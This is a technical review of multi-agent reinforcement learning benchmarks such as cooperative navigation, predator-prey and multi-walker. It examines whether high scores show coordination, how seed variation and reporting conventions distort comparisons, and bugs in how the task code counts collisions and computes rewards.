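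- The trained agents' actions depend on one another.

Researchers have tested the claims about baselines using hand-written rules and independent learners, and the results suggest that the particle tasks are easy. However, when Tessera and colleagues measured the behavior of trained policies to test for dependence between agents, they found more signs of coordination in the particle tasks than in any other set they examined.

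### Rules that ignore teammates

Besides the chasing rule for predators, Mao and colleagues wrote a rule for cooperative navigation that sends each agent to its nearest landmark. Their arena was 10 by 10, agents chose their velocities directly, and the reward was based on the distance between each landmark and an agent. The table shows average rewards over 50 runs.

| Method | Cooperative navigation | Predator-prey |
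|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues' method (default settings) | −1.268 | 3.589 |
| Chu and Ye's V2, with partly shared critics | −1.586 | 2.473 |
| MADDPG | −1.767 | 1.920 |
| Hand-written rule | −2.105 | 1.903 |
| Mao and colleagues' method without attention | −2.825 | 1.899 |

In navigation, the rule scored lower than every method except the one without attention, which sometimes failed to converge. Mao and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't account for teammates going to the same landmark, which happens in at least 78 per cent of random layouts. A team that scores clearly above the rule has probably learned to divide the landmarks to some extent.

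MADDPG improved on the rule by only 40 per cent as much as Mao and colleagues' method did. Even that comparison is uncertain, because MADDPG's figure of 1.767 is also the average distance that Lowe and colleagues reported in 2017 for three agents in an arena a fifth as wide. The match may be a coincidence, but if Mao and colleagues took the number from the earlier paper, MADDPG and the rule did not face the same task.

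Mao and colleagues also describe one episode using their own method. Two agents started nearest to the same landmark, while the third was close to the other two landmarks. All three first moved towards points between landmarks, then a few steps later each headed straight for a different landmark. This looks like agents adjusting to one another, although it is a single example.

In predator-prey, the rule, MADDPG and the method without attention all scored about 1.9, within 0.021 of each other. The method without attention sometimes produced agents that acted at random, so 1.9 may be close to what predators score without learning much. MADDPG's score may therefore not even show that its predators chased well.

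### What "greedy" means

The MPE2 documentation seems to conflict with the navigation result. In describing an option that limits each agent's view to its nearest teammates and landmarks, the Farama Foundation writes that cooperative navigation is "generally solvable" by agents that learn "locally-greedy covering policies". It cites no experiment and doesn't define "solvable".

Agents with a limited view can still see some of their teammates, so a greedy policy can take them into account. Suppose the agents match the agent and landmark that are closest together, set both aside, and repeat with the rest. In the worked example from cooperative navigation, C first gets the top landmark, at a distance of 0.30. A then gets the left one, at 0.32, and B gets the right one. This assignment has the smallest possible total distance, 1.47.

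The matching rule doesn't always find the best division, but it always assigns an agent to every landmark. It needs no planning or messages, and agents that see all the positions can each work out the same answer. It is still coordination, since B goes right only because A is closer to the left landmark. The nearest-landmark rule would send both agents left.

The documentation and Mao and colleagues' result can therefore both be right. A team does badly if it ignores its members' positions, but a simple rule that accounts for them may be enough to score well. If so, a high score in cooperative navigation is evidence of coordination, but of a kind that is easy to achieve.

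### Independent learners

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues compared several algorithms on both particle tasks, training each for 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps with five seeds. Their own method matched or beat the others, but independent DDPG, which makes no special provision for cooperation or credit assignment, was "already competitive". They therefore doubted that the particle tasks were challenging enough to validate their method.

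Their doubt about what the tasks can show about algorithms is reasonable. But the tasks may still require coordination, because independent learners can also learn to coordinate, as they did in the two-convention game. In predator-prey, however, Zhou and colleagues used prey that moved at random, so the predators had little need to coordinate.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger comparison of nine algorithms, all with parameter sharing. The prey in predator-prey followed a fixed policy pretrained with MADDPG. The table gives each algorithm's best average return during training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five seeds. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO, and COMA is a centralised method that estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's return.

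| Algorithm | Type of training | Cooperative navigation | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Independent | −132.6 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 2.8 |
| Independent A2C | Independent | −134.4 ± 1.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| IPPO | Independent | −133.9 ± 3.7 | 19.4 ± 2.9 |
| A2C with a centralised critic | Centralised critic | −129.9 ± 1.6 | 20.0 ± 7.2 |
| MAPPO | Centralised critic | −133.5 ± 3.1 | 18.5 ± 5.6 |
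| MADDPG | Centralised critic | −141.7 ± 1.7 | 12.5 ± 6.3 |
| COMA | Centralised critic | −204.3 ± 6.3 | 8.7 ± 4.4 |
| VDN | Combined team value | −131.0 ± 1.9 | 24.5 ± 2.2 |
| QMIX | Combined team value | −126.6 ± 3.0 | 31.2 ± 3.8 |

In navigation, the three independent methods scored within 2 points of each other, while the centralised ones ranged from −126.6 to −204.3. The choice of centralised method mattered far more than whether training was centralised. IPPO and MAPPO differed by only 0.3 points, though a centralised critic improved A2C's score by 4.5.

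Predator-prey gives more reason to think that learning as a team helps, since QMIX scored 41 per cent higher than independent Q-learning against the same prey. But the centralised critics gave no clear advantage. MAPPO scored slightly below IPPO, and the intervals for the two A2C versions overlapped.

IPPO's agents are also less independent in this comparison than the name suggests, because they share parameters, so each agent's experience changes its teammates' policies. Papoudakis and colleagues found that parameter sharing improved returns for most algorithms in the particle tasks, especially in predator-prey. IPPO's tie with MAPPO therefore doesn't show that agents with fully separate networks would have done as well.

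In the same paper, Papoudakis and colleagues had agents play the climbing game 25 times per episode. IPPO and MAPPO both ended at exactly 175, or 7 points per round. The best joint action would have earned 275, so both algorithms fell short, which comparing their scores only with each other would not reveal.

### When a centralised method wins

Predator-prey looks much harder for independent learners in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021). The predators did not share parameters, and the prey learned alongside them. Over five seeds, predators trained with independent Q-learning or independent PPO failed to learn to cooperate. MADDPG predators did slightly better than the Q-learners, and MAPPO predators scored much higher than all the others.

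Lee and colleagues infer from MAPPO's high score that its predators had learned to trap the prey together, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. Each team of predators faced prey trained with the same algorithm as the predators. The Q-learning prey became very good at escaping, so the Q-learning predators may have scored low because their prey was hard to catch. Lee and colleagues also used default settings for every algorithm and took independent PPO and MAPPO from different code libraries.

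Differences in setup may explain why MAPPO won clearly here but tied with IPPO in the earlier comparison. In that comparison, Papoudakis and colleagues used the same fixed prey for every algorithm, tuned the settings and let the predators share parameters. Lee and colleagues say their independent predators didn't cooperate because they didn't share parameters. Researchers would have to change one difference at a time to find out which mattered.

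Lee and colleagues also found that a centralised method can win where agents have little need to coordinate. They tested a two-player version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which the players share a score for shooting aliens. The players can move through each other, and each can do well by shooting as many aliens as possible. MAPPO still scored highest, which they attribute to its critic helping with credit assignment. MAPPO's lead in predator-prey could come partly from the same advantage.

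Tasks designed to require matching actions can produce much larger differences between algorithms. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 80 to 95 per cent for its method on such tasks, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for other methods. The method's agents combine information about all agents' observations and available actions before choosing, so part of the gain may come from communication during play.

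The same paper shows how an example can overstate the need for communication. Exactly two of five drones must climb. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time without exchanging any information. The success rate falls to 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ ≈ 35 per cent if we assume that all five drones climb with the same probability, 0.4. Fixed roles would also work in cooperative navigation.

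### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues tested whether trained agents use their memory and respond to one another. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios from seven sets of tasks, each with and without memory. They used ten seeds, tuned the settings for each scenario and gave every agent its own network.

The first measure compares returns:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory),

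where J is the average return of a trained team. Tessera and colleagues paired runs with the same seed, and counted a gain if a one-sided statistical test gave p < 0.05. They also required the agents' actions to depend on memory, beyond what the current observation explained.

The other three measures use mutual information. In the formulas, I(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y given Z, Aᵢ and Oᵢ are agent i's current action and observation, and τᵢ is its history up to the previous step.

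| What it measures | Formula | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Private information flow | I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ \| τⱼ, Oⱼ) | What agent i knows helps to predict agent j's action, beyond what j itself has seen |
| Same-step action coupling | I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ \| Oᵢ, Oⱼ) | The two agents' actions are linked beyond what their current observations explain |
| Directed influence over time | Average over steps of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ \| τⱼ) | Agent i's past helps to predict j's next action, beyond j's own past |

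Tessera and colleagues divide each value by the uncertainty that remains about agent j's action once the information after the bar is known. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.12 means agent i's information removes 12 per cent of the remaining uncertainty.

Estimates from limited data can be above zero even when there is no link. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. Shuffling preserves how often an agent used each action but breaks the connection between its actions and observations, history and teammates. A scenario passed if the original value was higher than the average after shuffling. For each scenario, the researchers used the highest value from any agent under any of the four training set-ups.

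| Set of tasks | Memory raises return | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (simulated battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (varied battles) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one body) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
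| Overcooked V1 (a shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (the kitchen with hidden information) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved returns in 43 per cent of scenarios. MPE was the only set whose scenarios all met every criterion. Its three scenarios were cooperative navigation, the speaker-and-listener game, and Simple Reference, in which each of two agents knows the other's target and can send messages about it.

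In cooperative navigation, the median gain from memory was 2.50 points of return, compared with 6.50 in Simple Reference and 14.84 in the speaker-and-listener game. If the 2.50 is one agent's return over the default 25 steps, memory added 0.1 per step, which equals a 0.2 reduction in the total distance with the default weights. The gain from MAPPO over IPPO was smaller, at 0.96, which fits the earlier finding that independent learners do well in this task.

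Private information flow was highest in cooperative navigation, where directed influence was about 0.12. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents respond to each other's paths to avoid choosing the same landmark. The agents had separate networks, so each could have learned to always go to a particular landmark. They would then have needed to respond to teammates only to avoid collisions.

### The noise test

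Tessera and colleagues also tested how much policies rely on their observations. They added random noise to every number observed by agents using IPPO policies without memory. The noise had a standard deviation of up to half that of the number itself, so at the highest noise level the original signal had four times the variance of the noise.

Returns fell further in cooperative navigation than in Simple Reference. The researchers had expected this because actions in cooperative navigation depended more closely on current observations. This result is evidence against the agents following a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what they observe.

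But the noise affected the landmarks and the agent's own position and velocity as well as its teammates' positions, so an agent that ignored its teammates and went to the nearest landmark would also have done worse. The effect could be large. When an agent and a landmark are at random positions, the distance between them along one axis has a standard deviation of about 0.82, and half of that, 0.41, is more than the agent's full width of 0.30. To test coordination, researchers could add noise only to teammates' positions and compare the drop in score with the drop caused by the same noise on the landmarks.

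### How far to trust the audit

The audit covers neither predator-prey nor multi-walker. The scenarios closest to multi-walker are those in MaBrax, but there the agents control different joints of one body and don't have to keep several bodies upright under a load. The perfect result for MPE is therefore not direct evidence about either task.

It also describes what trained policies do, which may differ from what a task requires, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge. Agents might learn to watch their teammates in a task where they could score just as well without doing so. They can also fail to learn behavior that would help. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to learn from others' hints and plays. Memory should help, but it gave no significant gain because the algorithms failed to make good use of it.

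#### Memory and unseen velocities

The gain from memory in cooperative navigation may simply come from agents using successive positions to estimate their teammates' velocities, which they don't observe. Memory can help walkers in the same way.

Tessera and colleagues did not test this inference. If it is correct, memory helps agents coordinate, but mainly by recovering a few numbers that the designer left out of the observations. Researchers could check by adding teammates' velocities. If the gain of 2.50 disappeared, agents in this task would have little need for more complex reasoning about hidden information.

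The benefit of memory also depends on the training set-up. In Simple Reference, Lee and colleagues found that memory greatly improved independent Q-learning. They found no difference for MAPPO, but Tessera and colleagues found that memory improved MAPPO in the same task.

#### A measure that should be zero

The exact value of private information flow should be zero in every scenario, even if the agents coordinate perfectly. Each agent chooses its action from its own observations and memory, plus its own random draw, so once those observations and that memory are known, nothing a teammate has seen can help predict the action. Any positive result must therefore come from errors in the estimate, which makes the measure hard to interpret.

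The audit shows that such errors can be large. A policy without memory acts only on its current observation, so its score for using history should also be zero. But in a MaBrax scenario with a simulated ant, IPPO policies without memory scored 0.46 on this measure, while those with memory scored 0.02.

A likely reason is that the estimate only partly accounts for the current observation. Past and current observations are similar, so some of the current observation's effect on actions is wrongly attributed to past observations. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it also breaks the link between actions and current observations, so the error doesn't appear in the shuffled data.

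The measure may still track something useful, since it detected private information flow in 20 per cent of the original Overcooked scenarios and in 82 per cent of those in the second version, whose designers hid information from the agents. But it can't show that agents in cooperative navigation respond to information only their teammates have.

Directed influence is better evidence than same-step coupling, whose true value can be positive only for agents with memory. Directed influence can be positive without memory because its formula leaves out agent j's current observation, which may show where agent i has just moved. In cooperative navigation, i's movement can affect j's action only if j responds to i's position or the two have collided, so an agent that simply went to its nearest landmark would have a true value close to zero. The measured 0.12 suggests that the trained agents responded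 to one another, though the same kind of estimation error may have raised it.

The threshold for passing was also low. If random errors were equally likely to put a result above or below the shuffled average, one set-up would pass by chance half the time, and at least one of four independent set-ups would pass 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Many scenarios still failed, so this kind of noise doesn't explain all the results. But the "3 of 3" result for the MPE scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence for a gain from memory is stronger because it comes from returns and a statistical test.

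### How both findings can be right

In cooperative navigation, the two bodies of evidence are largely consistent. The nearest-landmark rule leaves targets empty, so agents need some way to divide the targets among themselves. Independent learners can find one because they train together, see each other's positions and receive a reward at every step. The directed influence in Tessera and colleagues' audit suggests that they respond to their teammates. A score well above that of the nearest-landmark rule is therefore reasonable evidence that a team coordinates. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm can solve harder coordination problems, such as the climbing game, where IPPO and MAPPO both failed.

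The results conflict only if "requires coordination" means "requires an algorithm designed for coordination". Zhou and colleagues had good reason to doubt that high scores require such an algorithm, but their experiment did not test whether high scores require coordination.

In predator-prey, whether high scores require coordination depends on the prey. In at least one version, a team using the chasing rule matches MADDPG without coordinating. Against a trained prey, QMIX outscores independent Q-learning, which suggests that teamwork can raise scores. But Papoudakis and colleagues did not include a chasing rule, so the lead could partly reflect better pursuit by each predator. Running such a rule against the same prey would show how much of QMIX's 31.2 points a team could earn without teamwork.

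Neither body of evidence covers multi-walker. Walkers must closely match their speeds and heights to carry the package a long way, but they may not need to respond to one another to do so. If they share a network and start in the same posture, they may walk at nearly the same speed because they have learned the same gait. Uneven ground and the random push at the start would disturb that match. To test whether the walkers need to respond to one another, researchers could train a new team without access to the neighbours' positions or the package's angle and measure how far it gets.

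## Variation between training runs and between versions of a task

Most of the comparisons so far rest on averages over three to ten training runs. A researcher who repeats the work may get a different average for several reasons. A trained team's score varies between episodes because the starting positions differ. Training the same algorithm with a new seed produces a different team. Two programs that implement a task under the same name can also use different rules.

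### Episodes and training runs

Extra test episodes make the score of one trained team more precise, but they don't show how well the algorithm would do if someone trained it again. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the average return between training runs, and σ_ep the standard deviation of one team's return between episodes. The average over n runs, each with m test episodes, has a variance of

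σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm).

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs, σ_run, is 10 and the standard deviation between episodes within a run, σ_ep, is 30. With five runs and 100 episodes per run, the average has a standard error of 4.7. Testing each run on ten times as many episodes would lower that only to 4.5. Ten runs with 50 episodes each would lower it to 3.4 with the same total of 500 test episodes.

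Papers sometimes report only the variation between episodes. Pesce and Montana (2019), in *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-Driven Communication*, gave MADDPG agents a shared memory that they read and write as they act. In cooperative navigation with two agents, this method scored −2.27 ± 0.10 and plain MADDPG scored −2.30 ± 0.11, where ± is the standard deviation over 1,000 test episodes. The standard error of each average is only about 0.003, so the gap of 0.03 is unlikely to come from lucky starting positions, but it could still come from a lucky training run. If the true gap is 0.03 and σ_run, the standard deviation between training runs, is also 0.03, one new run of each method would reverse their order about one time in four. Pesce and Montana describe the results on this task as very similar.

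### Why teams differ from run to run

Chance affects single-agent training too, but agents in a team can amplify its early effects on one another. This is how a pair in the two-convention game can settle on A with one seed and on B with another.

In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) describe a similar process in a toy task where three agents cover three fixed landmarks. Early in training, the joint policy strongly linked the agents' actions, and they attribute this to ambiguity about which agent should take which landmark. The link weakened as the assignment became stable. Another run may settle on a different one of the six possible assignments.

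If all the conventions are equally good, the return doesn't depend on which one a run learns. The return varies between runs when some conventions are better than others, or when some runs never find a workable one.

An experiment with only a few seeds can miss variation between training runs. In Matignon and colleagues' trials of the climbing game, independent Q-learners found the best joint action, which is worth 11, in 16 per cent of runs. Suppose the remaining runs all ended at 7. The average would be 7.64, which no single run scores. An experiment with three seeds would have a 59 per cent chance of scoring 7 in every run, and the researchers would report a score of 7 with no variation. With ten seeds, the chance would still be 17 per cent.

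In multi-walker, some training runs can produce teams that stand still, with a return of about 0, while others produce teams that walk, with a return of about 150. Suppose 60 per cent of runs learn to walk under one algorithm and 50 per cent under another. With three seeds each, the better algorithm has more runs that learn to walk in only 44 per cent of experiments. The two tie in 31 per cent, and the worse algorithm has more in 25 per cent.

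In predator-prey, the predators' scores also vary with the prey's training run. If researchers train three predator teams and three prey and test every pairing, they get nine scores, but those scores still come from only three predator teams.

### How often a few seeds mislead

Suppose two algorithms' scores follow a normal distribution across runs, with the same standard deviation σ, and the true gap between their averages is δ. With n seeds each, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order is

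Φ(−(δ/σ)√(n/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Seeds per algorithm | Wrong order if the gap is half a standard deviation | Wrong order if the gap is one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 13% | 1% |
| 20 | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Ranking two algorithms correctly is easier than showing that the gap between them is unlikely to be chance. With ten seeds per algorithm, an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level detects a gap of half a standard deviation less than one time in five. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 64 seeds per algorithm.

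Many published gaps are smaller than this. In Papoudakis and colleagues' predator-prey comparison, IPPO led MAPPO by 0.9 points, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation if their confidence intervals use the t-distribution. Even if the true gap is that large, a rerun with five new seeds would put MAPPO ahead about 35 per cent of the time. Lowe and colleagues (2017) reported no measure of variation between their three seeds, so the same calculation can't be done for their scores.

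Comparing many algorithms also inflates the top score, because the algorithm that ranks first has usually benefited from chance. If nine equally good algorithms each run with five seeds, the highest average can be expected to lie about 0.66σ above the true mean, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Most of that lead should disappear if the experiment is repeated.

#### Picking the best run

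A score can also rise because researchers choose which result to report. The best of three runs lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. If a paper compares the best of five runs of a new method with the average of a baseline, the new method will appear better by 1.16 standard deviations on average, even if the two perform equally well.

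Scores from a single run are also inflated if researchers test the policy at intervals during training and report the highest result. Suppose they test an unchanging policy 200 times, with 32 episodes each time. The highest of the 200 averages will be almost half of σ_ep above the true average. Choosing the best saved policy is reasonable, since a user would do the same, but its reported score should come from new episodes.

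### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

An ordinary mean is sensitive to a few extreme runs, and a median ignores most of the information in the scores. The interquartile mean is a compromise that drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

If eight multi-walker runs have returns of −105, 0, 135, 138, 140, 145, 148 and 150, their mean is 93.9. The interquartile mean, which uses only the four scores from 135 to 145, is 139.5. It describes a typical run better but hides that a quarter of the runs failed. Failed runs can be the most important result in a team task, so researchers should also report how many there were.

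A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary such as the interquartile mean might change with other seeds. A program draws eight scores at random from the eight runs, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. When an experiment covers several tasks, a stratified bootstrap draws separately within each task, so every draw includes every task.

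The bootstrap resamples only the runs already performed, so its interval cannot reflect failures if none of those runs failed. If one run in five fails, an experiment with three seeds has a 51 per cent chance of including no failures, compared with 11 per cent for ten seeds. Resampling three seeds also gives only ten different sets of scores, and one resample in nine consists of the same run three times.

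### What papers report

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 tested their algorithms. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The papers followed no clear standard for the number of training runs, and many did not report how often they tested the agents or how many episodes they used. Around 40 per cent of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether that part caused the improvement.

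The same algorithm also scored very differently from paper to paper. Gorsane and colleagues compared published results for QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of simulated battles that was the only benchmark more popular than MPE. Different software versions and training lengths explained part of the disagreement on one battle map, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported.

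The choice of tasks can affect a comparison as much as the choice of seeds. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which had five runs per algorithm on 14 maps, and found that QMIX was better than VDN overall. When they kept only six maps, a typical selection with two each of easy, medium and hard, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Researchers who pick two or three particle tasks after seeing their results could change a comparison in the same way.

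Newer papers usually report some variation, but most still use fewer than ten seeds. Yu and colleagues used five in 2026, and Lee, Lee and Zhang used six. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) used five to compare eleven algorithms. *From Solo to Symphony* used three for multi-walker. Tessera and colleagues used ten in their audit.

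The ± after a score means different things in these papers. The table shows the value each convention would give for the same five runs with a standard deviation of 10.

| Source | Meaning of the ± or shaded band | Width for the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 75% confidence interval | ±6.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | One standard deviation | ±10 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | 95% confidence interval | ±12.4 |
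| Lee, Lee and Zhang | Two standard deviations | ±20 |

A reader comparing the papers by eye could think one algorithm is three times as stable as another even when the runs are identical.

The ± figures that Papadopoulos and colleagues report may not follow their stated convention of a 75 per cent interval over five seeds. In a cooking task, they give QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, a score of 86.67 ± 122.57, which is exactly the mean and standard deviation of three runs with returns of 0, 0 and 260. In cooperative navigation with eight agents, the ± is 14 for one algorithm and 6,200 for QPLEX. The calculation above assumes that both algorithms vary equally, so it would be far off for this pair, whatever the ± means.

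Computing time is one reason for using few seeds, but a weaker one in the particle tasks than elsewhere. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, training on cooperative navigation took about two hours for A2C with a centralised critic and more than four days for the slowest algorithms. Ten consecutive runs would take 20 hours for A2C and about 44 days for the slowest algorithms.

### A standard protocol

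Gorsane and colleagues propose default settings that would make papers easier to compare:

- Train each algorithm ten times. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as MADDPG and QMIX, get 2 million time steps, and those that learn only from new experience, such as MAPPO, get 20 million.
- Test the agents on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps.
- Take the best joint policy found during training and test it on 320 new episodes.
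- Report the mean return with a 95 per cent interval for each task, and the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval across tasks.
- Publish all settings, the code and the raw results.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also recommends reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another. When the algorithms' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, this probability is 64 per cent, which conveys how much their scores overlap better than saying that one average is higher. Performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score, would show the failed runs that an interquartile mean leaves out.

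The default training lengths come mostly from SMAC papers, and the number of episodes they allow depends on the task. Two million steps are 80,000 episodes of cooperative navigation but only 4,000 full-length episodes of multi-walker, where agents first have to learn to stand. Gorsane and colleagues accept that these defaults won't suit every task and want the designers of each environment to set their own.

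A more serious problem is that, to combine tasks, the protocol rescales returns so that the lowest return of any algorithm on each task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An algorithm's score therefore depends on which others are in the comparison. If we rescale Papadopoulos and colleagues' average returns for cooperative navigation with eight agents, QMIX scores 0.93, but its score drops to 0.52 when we leave out the two algorithms that did worst. Fixed reference points, such as a random policy and a good hand-written rule, would avoid this.

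### A test that found no seed effect

Pesce and Montana tested whether the seed mattered for their method on two variants of cooperative navigation with two agents. In the first, the agents must occupy the landmarks one after the other. In the second, they must occupy both at once, then swap and do so again. A statistical test of whether all seeds had the same average gave p = 0.836 for the first variant and p = 0.127 for the second. They conclude that their models are not sensitive to the seed.

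A high p-value is compatible with no seed effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. The size of the effect that the test could miss depends on the number of test episodes per seed, which is missing from the description of the test. In the main experiment, returns in the swapping task had a standard deviation of about 47 between episodes. With 1,000 episodes per seed, each seed's average would have a standard error of 1.5, and a high p-value would be good evidence that those particular runs performed alike. With ten episodes, the standard error would be 15, and the test could miss differences of 20 or 30 points.

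Pesce and Montana also use a significance threshold of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold makes a seed effect harder to detect, which favors a claim of stability, but neither of their results would have been significant at 0.05 either.

Even a small seed effect could matter for their comparison. On the swapping task, their method averaged 129.6 and MADDPG 125.6. If the true gap is 4 points and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, comparing one run of each would rank them in the wrong order 24 per cent of the time. The test covered only their own method, so it doesn't measure how much MADDPG varies. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, a test with five seeds will miss the failure 33 per cent of the time.

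### Version numbers and corrected rules

More seeds don't help if two papers ran different tasks. The version history in PettingZoo's documentation lists these corrections to multi-walker, among others:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 | Fixes to the observations |
| 5 | Fixes to the rewards and new settings |
| 6 | Further fix to the observations and large code improvements |
| 7 | Fix to a problem with collisions between walkers |
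| 8 | Further fix to the rewards, and terrain length becomes a setting |

The current version of multi-walker is 9, but the version history stops at 8. If one paper used version 4 and another used version 9, the rewards, the observations and the way walkers collide all differ between them. The history doesn't describe the errors or say how much they affected scores, so nobody can convert an old score into a new one. The only reliable way to compare the results is to retrain the old algorithm on the new version.

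The documentation also describes the 100-point penalty for failure in two ways. According to the main text, it doesn't apply to a team that merely runs out of time. In the list of settings, it applies if the walkers "fail to carry the package to the right edge". Read literally, that includes running out of time, so a team that stood still would lose 100 points. Sintes and colleagues report a return of about 0 for a team that barely moves, which fits the main text.

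#### Agents that collide with themselves

In cooperative navigation, the Farama Foundation's PettingZoo code overcounts collisions in its diagnostic data, but not in the penalty used for training. Separate functions calculate the two, and both check every agent in the list for overlap with the agent in question. Only the penalty function skips the agent itself. Since every agent is at distance zero from itself, the diagnostic function counts one extra collision per agent at every step, even if no two agents touch.

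Over an episode of 25 steps, that adds 25 false collisions per agent, or 75 for a team of three. For comparison, Lowe and colleagues reported 0.209 collisions per episode for MADDPG with three agents. In the uncorrected diagnostic count, two teams that rarely collide would both total around 75, even if one collided twice as often as the other. Subtracting 25 per agent corrects the count. The function also produces a reward figure that contains the same error and ignores the local_ratio setting, so it doesn't match the reward the agents trained on.

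OpenAI's original code makes this mistake in the training reward itself. Because the agents share the sum of their penalties, each return for a team of three is 75 points too low. Every policy loses the same amount, so the error doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change percentage improvements. A rise from −60 to −50 is an improvement of 17 per cent. With the error included, the same rise is from −135 to −125, an improvement of 7 per cent. Yu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 26.9 per cent on their particle tasks. When returns are negative, a figure like that depends partly on any constant the code adds to or subtracts from every return.

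#### Small changes with large effects

Terry and colleagues found that the order of two lines of code affected rewards in pursuit, a grid task from the same suite as multi-walker. The pursuers moved first, then the evaders moved at random, and then the program checked for captures. An evader that the pursuers had just surrounded could slip away before they earned the reward. Swapping the two lines raised the expected reward of a learned policy by up to 22 per cent. Terry and colleagues accept that letting evaders move second is a legitimate way to make the task harder, but nobody comparing scores across papers would know which order each paper had used.

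Scores alone can sometimes show that two experiments used different set-ups. In cooperative navigation with four agents, the best average return in Papadopoulos and colleagues' newer comparison is −767. Papoudakis and colleagues, whose software that comparison builds on, report scores between −127 and −204 for three agents. One extra agent can't explain the gap. If an episode had 25 steps, −767 would mean losing about 31 points per step. Even if all four agents received the full distance penalty and the program added the four penalties together, the average landmark would have to be 1.9 from its nearest agent, almost the full width of the square. The newer experiment probably used longer episodes or a different reward scale.

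### Recorded data and missing files

In offline learning, the algorithm trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything new in a simulator. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five prominent papers in this area and found many of the same problems, even though comparisons should be easier when everyone can train on the same recordings.

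Four of the five papers reported five seeds, and the other didn't give a number. All five compared their methods with a "multi-agent" version of CQL, a single-agent algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions that don't appear in the recordings. But they used that name for different algorithms, some built from MADDPG and some from methods that combine the agents' values. When Formanek and colleagues tested one version of each type, MADDPG with CQL did better on one battle map and QMIX with CQL did better on another. The ranking could also change with the length of training. On one map, QMIX with CQL led after 25,000 updates, but simple imitation of the recordings led after 50,000.

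Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines with ten seeds and compared them with the published scores. Their baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. For the four datasets from cooperative navigation, the baseline was independent DDPG with an added term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

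| Recordings of cooperative navigation | Best published score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 114.9 ± 2.6 | 104.9 ± 3.3 |
| Medium play | 65.0 ± 10.2 | 102.0 ± 10.7 |
| Mixed play from earlier in training | 52.2 ± 9.6 | 118.2 ± 7.8 |
| Random play | 62.2 ± 8.1 | 130.3 ± 15.7 |

The baseline did best with recordings of random play, and even beat the expert, possibly because random agents visit a wide range of positions and the reward in this task is informative at every step. An expert's recordings show little besides good play, and the added term keeps the policy close to it. The gaps in the last three rows are much larger than the variation between seeds, but Formanek and colleagues ran only their own baselines and copied the other scores from the papers, so differences in testing could contribute to the gaps.

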